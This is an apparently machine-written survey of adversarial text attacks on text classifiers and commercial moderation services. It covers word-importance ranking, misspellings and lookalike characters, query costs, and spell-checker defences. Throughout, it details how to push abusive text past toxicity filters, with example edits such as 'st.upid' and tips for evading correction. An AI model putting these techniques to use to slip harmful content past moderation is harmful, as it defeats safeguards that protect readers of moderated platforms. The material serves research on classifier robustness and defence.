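# Adversarial text attacks on deployed text classifiers, and their transfer from offline models

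## Text classifiers behind online services, and what an attacker can see

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative, or toxic or harmless. Several large companies rent out classifiers as online services. A newspaper's website, for example, sends each reader comment to the provider's servers, gets back a score, and applies its own rules to determine whether the comment appears. An adversarial text is one that someone has altered so that a classifier changes its label although a human reader would not. The alteration can be as small as one doubled letter. The classifier under attack is called the target classifier, or the "victim" in many papers. An attacker can search for adversarial texts by sending trial versions to the target, or can prepare them on a local model, a stand-in that runs on the attacker's own computer,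 and hope that they also fool the target.

### From characters to a score

Amazon Comprehend is a typical sentiment service. An example response in the Amazon Web Services documentation gives the highest-scoring label, "positive", and four confidence scores: 0.950 for positive, 0.031 for mixed, 0.014 for neutral and 0.009 for negative.

Perspective, a free toxicity service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, gives each comment a score between 0 and 1. The customer picks a threshold and treats every comment above it as toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) write in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that researchers have often used 0.7, frequently without reporting it. They add that the score does not correspond to any real quantity, such as the share of readers who would object. An attacker who edits a comment to lower its score from 0.92 to 0.65 gets it past a site with a threshold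 of 0.7 but not past one with a threshold of 0.5.

To compute a score, the classifier first splits the text into tokens, which in older designs are whole words. It looks up each word in its vocabulary, a fixed list, and fetches the word's vector, a row of perhaps 300 numbers. Training gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. All strings missing from the list share a single vector, labeled "unknown". The attack in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) exploits this weakness. Six lowercase letters can form about 309 million strings, and any vocabulary contains only a tiny fraction of them. A misspelling such as "idiiot" is therefore almost certain to be treated as "unknown", which removes the insult from the classifier's input even though a person can still read it.

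Later classifiers, including those built on Google's language model BERT, split an unlisted word into subword pieces, shorter fragments that the vocabulary does contain, so few strings end up as "unknown". A misspelled insult still breaks into different fragments from the correct spelling, with different vectors. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes fixed vocabularies as vulnerable to misspellings for this reason. The paper's own model for Perspective has no vocabulary. It takes the text as raw bytes and learns to group neighbouring bytes into blocks of one to four. In a test that swapped letters for lookalikes, it beat the older models at every rate of substitution, but every model's accuracy fell as the rate rose.

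### The attack as a constrained search

Write F for the target classifier, x for the original text and y for its correct label, and suppose that F(x) = y. The attacker looks for a text x' that satisfies two conditions:

F(x') ≠ F(x) and Sim(x, x') ≥ ε

Sim is an automatic score for how close two texts are in meaning, and ε is the lowest score the attacker will accept. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) state the problem in nearly this form in *TEXTBUGGER*. The version above is untargeted because any wrong label will do. A targeted attack requires one particular wrong label. If there are only two labels, the two kinds of attack are the same. The second condition approximates a human judgement, so a text can satisfy it and still seem to a reader to differ in meaning.

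*TextAttack* (2020), which presents a software library for running such attacks, splits each attack into four components. A goal function checks whether the label has changed, constraints rule out texts that differ too much from the original, a transformation proposes edits, and a search method picks which edits to try. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) adopts this scheme and treats every attack as a constrained search. A sentence of 20 words with five possible replacements for each word has 6^20 versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion, so practical methods first identify the few words worth changing.

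Attacks on image classifiers came first, and the mathematics behind them does not carry over to text. An image is a list of pixel values, which can be changed by tiny amounts. The attacker adds a small change, x' = x + Δx, keeping the size of Δx below a limit, and uses the gradient (the rate at which the classifier's confidence changes with each input number) to choose whether to raise or lower each value. Text is discrete, so no word lies a hundredth of the way from "good" to "bad". An attacker can move a word's vector along the gradient, but the resulting vector matches no word, and Gao and colleagues warn that the nearest real word may be totally irrelevant.

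Human readers are the other obstacle, because they can see a changed word, whereas they cannot see a tiny shift in an image's pixel values. A single word can also reverse the meaning of a sentence. Li and colleagues found that in some sets of word vectors "better" is very close to "worst", because the two words appear in the same kinds of sentence. Swapping one for the other may well flip the classifier's label, but it also flips the human reader's label because it changes what the review means.

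### Four kinds of access

How hard the search is depends on what the attacker can observe.

| Access | What the attacker has | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The target's parameters, and so its gradients | Gradient-based |
| Score | The confidence for each label, for any text sent | Score-based, soft-label |
| Label-only | The winning label, for any text sent | Decision-based, hard-label |
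| None | Nothing from the target; the text comes from elsewhere, usually a local model | Blind, hard black-box, transfer |

The common term "black-box" can mean any of the last three, so it is worth checking which one a paper has in mind.

With white-box access, an attacker can compute the gradient once to estimate how much every word in the text affects the classifier's output. Almost nobody has this access to a commercial service, but it is still relevant to attacks on services because an attacker always has it for a local model.

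With score access, the attacker edits the text, submits it (each submission is one query) and sees how much the classifier's confidence changes. This works well but can take many queries. *Learning to Attack* (Zang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) cites one score-based method that needed more than 2,000 per text on average. With label-only access, nearly every trial edit returns the same label as before, so the attacker cannot tell whether it helped. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes label-only attacks as more challenging than those that use gradients or scores.

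Zang and colleagues judged attacks with no access to the target mostly unsatisfactory. They were considering random misspellings, distracting extra sentences and paraphrases, none of them tuned on a local model, so this judgment does not apply to texts prepared on one. *Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) defines the no-access setting more strictly. The attacker sees neither scores nor labels, trains the local model on different data from the target's, and gets one attempt per text.

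### What a service shows, and what a query costs

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services. All five return confidence scores and let the customer set the threshold, but none gives access to parameters or gradients. The audit lists a model type only for Amazon (a multilingual relative of BERT), though Lees and colleagues had already published the design of Perspective's byte-level model in 2022. A customer can therefore see the scores but, for most of these services, has very little information for choosing a local model that resembles the target.

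Someone who posts a comment on a moderated site sees less than a customer of the classifier service does. Na and colleagues point out that outsiders may see how a system behaves but rarely see the output of the classifier inside it. This offers limited protection, because an attacker who knows which service a site uses can often open an account with the same provider and tune the text there using the full scores. The attacker then has to guess only the site's threshold.

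Providers limit how fast customers can send queries, and most charge for them. The table uses the limits and prices listed in the audit. The last two columns are calculated from these for an attack that sends a 300-character text 2,000 times, about the number of queries that Zang and colleagues considered impractical.

| Service | Queries per second | Price | Time for 2,000 queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
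| OpenAI Moderation | 25 | Free | 80 seconds | $0 |
| Perspective | 1 | Free | 33 minutes | $0 |
| Azure Content Moderator (paid) | 10 | $0.40 per 1,000 calls | 200 seconds | $0.80 |
| Google Natural Language (moderation) | 10 | $0.0005 per 100 characters | 200 seconds | $3.00 |
| Amazon Comprehend | 20 | $0.0001 per 100 characters | 100 seconds | $0.60 |

These prices are no real obstacle to someone who wants to get one text through, but the cost starts to matter at scale. A thousand such texts would cost $600 on Amazon and $3,000 on Google, and would take 23 days on Perspective at the standard rate. Billing rules add a little to the cost. AWS's *Amazon Comprehend* page lists a minimum charge of 300 characters per request, and Google Cloud's *Cloud Natural Language pricing* says each sentiment request is rounded to the nearest 1,000 characters, so an attacker who sends sentences one at a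 time can pay for far more text than they submit.

Providers could also watch for signs of an attack. Na and colleagues argue that a long run of queries would easily look suspicious. But volume alone did not stop the audit, in which the auditors sent more than five million queries in total and ran one experiment against Perspective and Microsoft continuously for two weeks.

### How papers count success

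The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds a misclassified version. If a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 texts right and the attack flips 600 of those, the success rate is 75 percent. Dividing by all 1,000 texts would give 60 percent. Some papers report the fall in accuracy instead, as Gao and colleagues do.

The condition "correctly classified" is important for commercial services because they often misclassify unaltered text. In tests by Li and colleagues, Amazon's service labelled only 75.3 percent of unaltered film reviews correctly. If every misclassified review counted as a successful attack, the success rate would be about 25 percent before anyone altered a review.

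The transfer rate is the share of adversarial texts made on one model that another model also misclassifies. Its denominator contains only the texts that fooled the first model, so it overstates the share of original texts on which an attacker succeeds against the target. If an attack succeeds on the local model for 90 percent of texts and a quarter of the results transfer, the attack fools the target for 22.5 percent of the originals.

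### From hand-made misspellings to automated attacks

The first well-known attack on a deployed toxicity service was done by hand. On 24 February 2017, shortly after Perspective's launch, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues typed altered phrases into its public demonstration page, as described in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017). They took nine abusive phrases from the site's own samples, with scores from 79 to 91 percent, and changed the insulting words by doubling a letter, swapping two letters, putting a dot inside a word or spacing out all the letters. Every score fell to 20 percent or below. Changing "idiot" to "idiiot" lowered one phrase's score from 84 to 20 percent, and changing "stupid" to "st.upid" lowered another's from 86 to 2 percent.

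They also ran the opposite test, negating the same phrases. "It's not stupid and wrong" still scored 83 percent, against 89 for the original, and all nine negated versions scored 65 percent or higher. Together, the two results suggest that the score depended much more on particular words than on the sentence's meaning.

Hosseini and colleagues found that most random or misspelled words got the same score, 34 percent. A model could produce this result by treating every word outside its vocabulary as the same "unknown" entry. That cannot fully explain the system's behavior, because they also found it somewhat robust to random misspellings of abusive words, so some typos must have worked better than others. Edits that worked in one phrase usually worked in another, and they pointed out that an attacker could therefore compile a dictionary of misspellings to reuse.

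This is only a demonstration, because the researchers kept trying edits on each of nine phrases until one worked, and their paper gives no success rate. Automated methods followed in 2018. Gao and colleagues used a classifier's scores to rank the words in a text, then misspelled the top few. Li and colleagues combined misspellings with word replacements and tested the attack on a range of commercial services, including Perspective, where it succeeded on 60.1 percent of texts.

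### The closing of Perspective

Perspective later became a standard target. The 2026 survey by Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it, 83 of which mainly evaluate it. Most of those 83 test its ordinary accuracy, and the survey does not count attacks separately. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service stays active until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw accepted requests for access and larger quotas only until February 2026, and it offers no help moving to another tool.

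After that date, nobody can rerun a published attack on Perspective or check whether an old adversarial text still works. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. The archive is of limited use for research on attacks, because it can supply the score of an original comment but not the scores of the new texts that an attack has to test.

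Exact replication was already impossible because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers or letting users stay on an old version. The survey cites a case where rescoring the same standard set of prompts cut the number labelled toxic by 49 percent. The service also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation did not mention, so edits beyond that point did not affect the score. Because the model changed over time, an attack success rate against Perspective applies only to the version running in the month of the test, and a difference between 2018 and 2023 figures may reflect the retraining as much as the attack. OpenAI's moderation service, the obvious free replacement, has the same problem, since OpenAI can change the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest" at any time.

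## Finding the words that decide the prediction

Since nobody can try every possible version of a text, most attackers work in two steps. They first give every word an importance score, which measures how much it contributes to the current prediction. Then they alter the words one at a time in descending order of score, keeping the alteration that lowers the classifier's confidence most, and stop when the label changes. For a 20-word sentence with five possible replacements per word, this takes at most 121 queries: one for the original text, 20 to score the words and 100 to try every replacement.

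The method relies on a few words having most of the influence on the prediction. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the TextFooler attack, reports that only some keywords strongly influence a classifier. Changing those words first keeps the number of edits small, which helps preserve the text's meaning.

Some attacks, such as particle swarm optimisation, skip the ranking. Particle swarm optimisation keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the best ones. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) ran it against BERT on Yelp reviews, using synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. It succeeded on 74.9 percent of texts but needed 28,971 queries for each success. An attack that ranked words by deleting them succeeded on 54.3 percent with 238 queries.

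### Scores from gradients

Write F_y(x) for the classifier's confidence in the predicted label y, and w1 … wn for the words of the text x. With white-box access, Li and colleagues score each word by a partial derivative in their attack TextBugger:

C(wi) = ∂F_y(x) / ∂wi

The derivative, or gradient, measures how fast the confidence changes as the word's vector changes. It has one entry for each of the vector's hundreds of entries, so an attacker has to condense it into one number. Yoo and colleagues use its length, and average over the pieces if the model splits the word.

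A derivative describes the effect of very small changes to a word's vector, but an edit replaces that vector with another that may be far away. Gao and colleagues approximate the resulting change in the classifier's output as ΔF(x) ≈ (wi' − wi) · ∂F(x)/∂wi, where wi is the original vector and wi' is its replacement. The approximation is reliable only when the two vectors are close together.

### Scores from queries

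An attacker with score access can measure the effect of removing a word directly. TextBugger and TextFooler both use deletion:

C(wi) = F_y(w1 … wn) − F_y(w1 … wi−1, wi+1 … wn)

Gao and colleagues' attack, DeepWordBug, can instead put the "unknown" entry in the word's place:

R(wi) = F_y(w1 … wn) − F_y(w1 … wi−1, unknown, wi+1 … wn)

Either method takes n + 1 queries. A customer of an online service cannot insert the model's internal "unknown" entry, but a nonsense string has the same effect if the model has a whole-word vocabulary. A subword model splits the string into fragments, which can affect the score.

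DeepWordBug has three other scores, which Gao and colleagues designed for recurrent networks, models that read a text one word at a time. The head score measures how much a word adds to the words before it, and the tail score how much it adds to the words after it. The combined score adds the two, with a weight λ that the attacker chooses:

Head(wi) = F_y(w1 … wi) − F_y(w1 … wi−1)

Tail(wi) = F_y(wi … wn) − F_y(wi+1 … wn)

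Combined(wi) = Head(wi) + λ · Tail(wi)

Someone who can read a recurrent network's output after every word can get all the head scores in a single pass. A customer who sees only the final output has to send each shortened text as a separate query.

Gao and colleagues compared the scores on eight datasets, allowing up to 30 character edits per text. They attacked an LSTM (a recurrent network) that read words and a CNN (a network that looks for patterns in short stretches of text) that read single characters. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, relative to accuracy before the attack.

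| Ranking | Word-level LSTM | Character-level CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8% | 11.0% |
| Gradient | 21.0% | 22.1% |
| Replacement by "unknown" | 63.0% | 48.6% |
| Head | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| Tail | 68.1% | 31.8% |
| Combined | 64.4% | 30.4% |

The gradient figure for the LSTM is corrected from the published average of 16.5 percent, which counts a fall in accuracy from 90.5 to 48.5 percent on one dataset as a 10 percent decrease instead of 46 percent. Even after the correction, gradients did much worse than the query-based scores. The head score was no better than random order on the CNN, so replacement by "unknown" is the safer choice for an attacker who does not know the target's design.

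Gao and colleagues concluded that the gradient is a poor measure of importance, but later results were more favourable. In the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues, deletion and "unknown" did at least as well as gradients in 12 of 15 comparisons, but the margins were often small. On the Yelp reviews mentioned above, gradient ranking succeeded on 53.7 percent of texts, against 54.3 percent for deletion. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) used importance scores for defence, to find words that an attacker had already changed, and gradients ranked those words higher than the other scores tested. Gradients are thus a reasonable choice on a local model, where computing them requires no queries to the target.

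### A worked example

In this invented example, a classifier labels the review "Slow plot but truly wonderful acting" positive with a confidence of 0.90. The numbers below are also invented, and the combined score uses λ = 1.

| Word | Confidence without it | Deletion score | Rank by deletion | Head | Tail | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.94 | −0.04 | 6 | −0.30 | −0.04 | −0.34 |
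| plot | 0.89 | 0.01 | 5 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| but | 0.84 | 0.06 | 3 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| truly | 0.82 | 0.08 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| wonderful | 0.35 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| acting | 0.88 | 0.02 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The deletion scores take seven queries, one for the full review and one for each word left out. The combined score takes 12: the full review, five shorter beginnings, five shorter endings and an empty text. Both methods rank the words in the same order here, although the head and tail scores differ for "but". The word gets credit in the head score for softening "Slow plot", while the tail score is computed without those two words.

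The attacker now tries three substitutes for "wonderful". "Marvellous" gives a confidence of 0.81, "remarkable" 0.66 and "wondrous" 0.58, so the attacker keeps "wondrous" and moves on to "truly". Replacing it with "really" gives 0.56, and "genuinely" gives 0.47, which makes the label negative. The attack has used 12 queries, seven for ranking and five for substitutes, and changed two of the six words. The result, "Slow plot but genuinely wondrous acting", still reads as praise for the acting.

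### When deletion already changes the label

TextFooler uses the deletion score as long as the label stays the same without the word. If the label changes from y to some other label z, Jin and colleagues add the rise in confidence for z:

I(wi) = F_y(x) − F_y(x∖wi), if the label stays y

I(wi) = [F_y(x) − F_y(x∖wi)] + [F_z(x∖wi) − F_z(x)], if the label becomes z

Here x∖wi is the text without wi. With two labels, the second line doubles the score, because the confidences add up to 1 and z gains whatever y loses. In the example, the score for "wonderful" goes from 0.55 to 1.10. The doubling never changes the ranking of the words, because any word whose deletion flips the label already causes a larger drop in y's confidence than any word whose deletion does not.

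With three or more labels, the extra term can change which word ranks first. Suppose a classifier gives a news story 0.60 for business, 0.30 for science and 0.10 for sport (invented numbers again). Deleting one word changes these to 0.42, 0.40 and 0.18. The label is still business, so the word's score is the drop in business, 0.18. Deleting another word instead gives 0.44, 0.46 and 0.10, which changes the label to science. That word's score is the 0.16 business lost plus the 0.16 science gained, or 0.32, so it ranks first.

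*BeamAttack* (2023) keeps both cases but replaces the word with an out-of-vocabulary marker, whereas TextFooler deletes it. TextFooler scores common function words such as "the" and "when", then removes them from the list because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar. Filtering them out before scoring would save one query for each and leave the order of the other words unchanged.

### Saving queries on long texts

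Deletion costs one query per word, which adds up on a long review. Li and colleagues observe that most sentences in a review describe facts and only a few carry the opinion. With score access, TextBugger therefore starts with sentences:

1. It splits the text into sentences and sends each one to the target by itself.
2. It drops every sentence whose label differs from that of the whole text.
3. It sorts the rest by their confidence for the original label.
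4. It ranks and alters the words of the top sentence, and moves to the next sentence only if the label has not yet changed.

For a 200-word review made up of ten 20-word sentences, ranking every word directly takes 201 queries. If changes to the top sentence are enough to change the prediction, TextBugger's ranking takes only 31: one for the whole text, ten for the sentences and 20 for the words. If it has to work through all ten sentences, it takes 211, ten more than ranking every word directly. The filter can also give misleading results, since a sentence such as "None of that happened" means little on its own and may get the wrong label.

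The timings that Li and colleagues report are broadly consistent with the filter saving time on long texts. Against Google, IBM and Microsoft, TextBugger was seven to eight times as fast as DeepWordBug on film reviews averaging 216 words, but only 2.5 to 3.5 times as fast on reviews averaging 32 words. Against Amazon, however, its advantage was larger on the short reviews. The two attacks also alter words differently, so the difference in speed cannot all be attributed to the filter.

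*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) builds on an earlier method, BinarySelect, which deletes each half of the text in turn, keeps the half that matters more to the prediction, and repeats until one word is left. Finding one word this way in a 215-word review takes about 16 queries. An attack that changes 19 words would need about 300 queries if each search started afresh, more than the 215 needed to score every word. In the paper's tests on film reviews with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, BinarySelect used more queries in total than ordinary ranking, 484 against 425.

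The paper's own best method for DistilBERT splits the text into sentences, splits long sentences further, and scores single words once a piece is short enough. It needed 362 queries, a quarter fewer than BinarySelect but only 15 percent fewer than ordinary ranking, and succeeded on 98 percent of texts. Against Llama 3, Meta's language model, sentence splitting did not reduce the number of queries. Its best version needed 436, while ordinary ranking needed 430.

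Ranking words with fewer queries has a limited effect on the total, because testing substitutes often takes more queries than ranking. TextFooler sent BERT an average of 1,134 queries per film review. The reviews averaged 215 words, so ranking, at one query per word, accounted for about a fifth of the total. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) reports a larger reduction, with 75 percent fewer queries on average than earlier attacks. Its method combines an attention mechanism, which assigns weights to words, with a hashing technique that groups similar inputs.

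An attacker can also rank the words without consulting the target. Hossam, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks using Target Information*, found that using some of the target's outputs and data raised the success rate and lowered the average number of queries.

### Weighting a word by its best substitute

A word can be decisive and still have no substitute that changes the classifier's output much. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, therefore include the effect of the best substitute in the score. Their method, PWWS, starts with a word's saliency S(wi), which is the drop in confidence when "unknown" takes the word's place. It then tries every synonym of the word and records the largest drop in confidence, ΔP*(wi). The final score is

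H(wi) = φ(S)i · ΔP*(wi), where φ(S)i = e^S(wi) / [e^S(w1) + … + e^S(wn)]

The function φ, called softmax, turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1.

In the invented review, suppose that each word's saliency equals its deletion score. "Wonderful" has a weight of 0.25, and its best substitute lowers the confidence by 0.32, so its score is 0.081. Suppose also that changing "Slow" to "Sluggish" lowers the confidence by 0.35. "Slow" has a weight of 0.14, so its score is 0.049, which moves it from last place to second. Deleting "Slow" raises the confidence, but replacing it with a more negative synonym lowers it. The two words' weights are also closer together than their saliencies, 0.55 and −0.04, so the substitute's effect on the confidence strongly affects the order.

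Ren and colleagues tested PWWS on a CNN that classified film reviews. It cut accuracy from 86.6 to 5.5 percent while changing 3.8 percent of the words. Ranking words by saliency alone cut accuracy to 9.6 percent and changed 14.4 percent of the words. PWWS needs many queries, though, because it tries every synonym of every word before changing any. Yoo and colleagues found that in 8 of 15 experiments PWWS used more queries than greedy search, which tries every possible substitution again after each edit. Greedy search was also slightly more successful on average.

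### How much the ranking contributes

To measure the value of TextFooler's word ranking, Jin and colleagues ran attacks on BERT that chose which words to replace at random. They kept the share of changed words and the method of picking substitutes the same.

| Dataset | Words changed | Accuracy before attack | After attack, ranked | After attack, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (short film reviews) | 16.7% | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% |
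| AG (news topics) | 22.0% | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% |
| SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 18.5% | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% |

Ranking raises the attack success rate from 21 to 87 percent on MR, from 14 to 87 percent on AG, and from 34 to 96 percent on SNLI.

Li and colleagues report an even wider gap. Changing a random 10 percent of words fooled their three local models on 0.8 to 2.7 percent of texts. TextBugger, which ranks words by gradient, fooled them on 80.2 to 95.2 percent while changing about the same share of words or fewer. Li and colleagues don't say how the baseline chose what change to make to each word. If it chose at random, the ranking explains only part of the gap.

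Random order looks much better when the attacker may change as many words as necessary. Yoo and colleagues tested it against BERT on Yelp reviews, using WordNet synonyms. It succeeded on 53.9 percent of texts, almost the same as deletion, and used half as many queries because it skipped the scoring, but it changed 11.2 percent of words, compared with 9.4 percent for deletion. With substitutes from HowNet, a different lexical database, random order succeeded on 72.3 percent of texts, compared with 91.9 percent for deletion.

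Ren and colleagues also tried replacing words from left to right, using the best synonym for each. This matched or beat saliency ranking in three of six tests. The large gaps in the first two studies come from comparisons that limited how many words a random attack could change. Given enough changes, an attack in any order will usually reach the important words, so ranking mainly reduces the number of edits needed.

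### Where the ranking goes wrong

*Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2020) points out that deleting a word to score it, or replacing it with "unknown", can make the sentence ungrammatical. The score may then reflect the odd sentence as well as the missing word. The paper proposes filling the gap with words that a language model rates as likely there, but each filler word requires an attacker to send another query to the classifier. Scoring also requires the classifier's confidence values, so attacks that see only labels need other methods.

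Deleting one word at a time can also understate the importance of words that interact. If a review calls a film "dull and tedious", deleting either adjective leaves the label negative because the other remains, so both can get low scores even though they decide the prediction together. LIME partly addresses this by fitting a simple model to the classifier's predictions on many copies of the text with different combinations of words removed, so some copies lack both adjectives. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) adds LIME as a way to rank words.

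Finally, the ranking goes out of date after the first edit, because its scores describe the original text. In the invented review, "but" might matter more once "wonderful" has gone, yet the ranking still places it third. Greedy search avoids this by checking all the remaining words again after every change, but the number of trial substitutions then grows with the square of the text's length. For the 20-word sentence it could reach 1,050, compared with 100 for a fixed ranking.

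In the Yelp test with WordNet synonyms, greedy search had a success rate of 63.2 percent, compared with 54.3 percent for deletion ranking. It also halved the share of changed words to 4.8 percent, but it used 1,480 queries, about six times as many. On SNLI's very short texts, greedy search succeeded more often and used fewer queries, 19 compared with 30, because scoring the words first took more queries than it saved.

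Beam search also guards against a bad early choice. At each step it extends each of several partly altered texts in several ways and keeps only the most promising results. The 2025 BeamAttack study argues that the usual one-by-one replacement can change words unnecessarily. Its method selects the text closest in meaning to the original from those that beam search finds. Yoo and colleagues found that keeping eight versions raised the success rate on the Yelp reviews from 63.2 to 67.3 percent, but took 9,674 queries.

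*SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different repair, which is to undo edits. It repeats the ranking, deliberately changes too many words, and then restores the original words where the changes helped least. It runs this search on local models, so the extra trials require no queries to the target.

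## Misspellings, lookalike characters and invisible characters

Once an attacker knows which words affect the classifier's decision, the easiest way to alter them is to change a character or two and leave each word recognisable. People read such misspellings easily, and Gao and colleagues cite a psychology study in which swapped letters slowed reading by only about 11 percent. Most classifiers are much less robust to them, and the effect of a misspelling depends on how the classifier splits text into tokens.

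### What the classifier receives

A word-level model treats "terible" as an unknown word, and a subword model breaks it into unfamiliar pieces. A character-level model still receives seven of the eight letters of "terrible" in order, so one might expect it to be the least affected.

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) attacked sentiment classifiers by trying every permitted edit until the label flipped. The character-level and subword models were more vulnerable than the word-level one. Nearly all misspellings of a word give a word-level model the same input, so an attacker who fails with one misspelling gains little by trying another. Character-level and subword models receive a different input for each misspelling, and an eight-letter word has about 180 versions with one extra letter inside it, any of which might work.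 Two edits per sentence reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing.

Gao and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite, since their attack did more damage to a word-level model than to a character-level one. But they didn't search for the best edit to each word, and their limit of 30 edits per text favoured the attack on the word-level model. Their news stories averaged 41 words, or 603 characters, so 30 edits could turn about three quarters of the words into "unknown" but change only 5 percent of the characters.

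The "unknown" vector can also favour one label. In a collection of Enron emails, Gao and colleagues found that 70 percent of the "unknown" tokens were in spam. Misspelling a word therefore pushed a message towards the spam label, which helps an attacker who wants a legitimate email blocked but doesn't help a spammer.

### Choosing the edit

DeepWordBug has four edits. TextBugger has five, which its designers call "bugs", and restricts most of them to keep the word readable.

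| Edit | DeepWordBug | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Any two adjacent letters ("Artist" to "Artsit") | Two adjacent letters, not the first or last, in words longer than four letters ("foolish" to "fooilsh") |
| Delete | Any letter ("Artst") | Any letter except the first and last ("folish") |
| Insert | A random letter ("Articst") | A space, in words shorter than six letters ("weak" to "wea k") |
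| Substitute a character | A random letter ("Arxist") | A similar-looking character or a neighbouring key ("fo0lish") |
| Substitute the word | Not used | One of the five nearest words in a set of word vectors ("silly") |

The limit on inserted spaces is there because a space might split a long word into two real ones. The paper's example of a successful attack on Perspective swaps the last two letters of a four-letter swear word, so the software may have applied the rules more loosely than the paper describes.

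DeepWordBug limits the total edit distance, which counts a swap as two changes and the other edits as one. The choice of edit hardly mattered against a word-level model, since nearly every misspelling became "unknown". Swapping did worst because each swap used up twice as much of the limit.

TextBugger tests its edits before choosing. For a word w in the current text x, it makes one bug of each kind, b1 … b5, and computes

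score(bk) = F_y(x) − F_y(x with bk in place of w)

TextBugger keeps the bug that lowers the classifier's confidence most. This takes up to five queries per word, but Li and colleagues suggest that it is one reason TextBugger altered fewer words than DeepWordBug, which picks its edit at random.

On film reviews, TextBugger mostly inserted spaces against Amazon and Microsoft Azure, and substituted characters against IBM Watson and Facebook's fastText. On toxic comments, character substitution was the most common edit against every service, and word substitution the least common. Li and colleagues suggest that vocabularies built from very large amounts of text already contain many ordinary typos, but few strings such as "fo0lish".

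Changing only a word's capitalization could also affect a prediction, as when "no" became "No" in one film review. Li and colleagues found that such changes were common in attacks on both local models and online services. They guess that the models were trained without converting text to lower case, so "no" and "No" had different vectors. TextBugger counts this edit as a word substitution, and a spell checker would usually not flag it.

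### Whether readers notice

Li and colleagues tested their adversarial texts on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They mixed 500 adversarial texts with 500 unaltered ones, drawn from film reviews and toxic comments, and asked the workers to label each text and mark anything that looked wrong. They collected 3,177 valid annotations from 297 workers, each of whom could label at most 20 texts.

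Readers gave 94.9 percent of the adversarial texts their original label, compared with 95.5 percent of the unaltered texts. Nearly all the mistakes in both groups involved a few ambiguous texts. So the edits barely changed what people took the texts to mean in these two tasks.

The readers spotted 30.1 percent of the inserted bugs. Inserted spaces were the easiest to find, followed by character substitutions, where readers mostly caught "0" for "o" and seldom "1" for "l". Word substitutions were the hardest.

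Readers can miss most individual bugs and still notice at least one in a text. A toxic comment in these experiments typically had about six altered words. If a reader has a 30 percent chance of spotting each one, independently of the others, the chance of spotting at least one is 88 percent. But noticing an error is weak evidence of an attack, because ordinary online writing is full of errors. The sampled texts contained many mistakes before they were altered, and readers found 38 percent of those.

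### Correcting the spelling first

If people can work out the intended word, software might too. Li and colleagues passed their adversarial texts through Microsoft's context-aware spell checker before sending them to the classifiers. TextBugger's success rate fell from 100 to 32.2 percent against Azure on film reviews, and from 60.1 to 35.6 percent against Perspective. Across all the services and models tested, between 14.8 and 42.7 percent of attacks still worked after correction.

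The edits that the spell checker repaired most often were inserted spaces in film reviews and deletions in toxic comments. It repaired fewer than 10 percent of word substitutions, since replacement words such as "silly" are spelled correctly. An attacker who expects a spell checker can therefore use more word substitutions.

This test also favours the defender, because TextBugger selected its edits without the spelling checker in place. If a service corrected spelling internally, the attacker would see scores for the corrected text. An edit that the checker repaired would not lower the classifier's confidence, so TextBugger would tend to select a different edit.

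Gao and colleagues put a simple autocorrector in front of a word-level model that sorted news stories into four topics. The model's accuracy on unaltered stories was 88.5 percent.

| Edit to each chosen word | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy with autocorrector |
|---|---|---|
| Insert one letter | 12.3% | 82.1% |
| Swap two letters | 14.8% | 77.3% |
| Substitute one letter | 12.3% | 74.9% |
| Delete one letter | 14.1% | 62.4% |
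| Substitute two letters | 11.9% | 54.5% |
| Delete two letters | 14.3% | 33.7% |

Deletion is harder to repair than insertion because it removes information. "Tem" could come from "team", "term" or "them". Deleting two letters almost defeated the corrector, but it also makes short words hard for people to read. The experiment did not test whether people could still read the altered words.

Pruthi and colleagues trained a word recogniser to correct misspellings. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, so "beuatiful" and "beautiful" have the same representation. A recurrent network reads these representations in sequence and predicts the intended words, using the rest of the sentence as context. A second recogniser with a larger vocabulary handles any words the first doesn't recognise. On reviews with a mixture of typos,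 this system got 6.9 percent of words wrong, compared with 11.2 percent for the best free spell checker they found.

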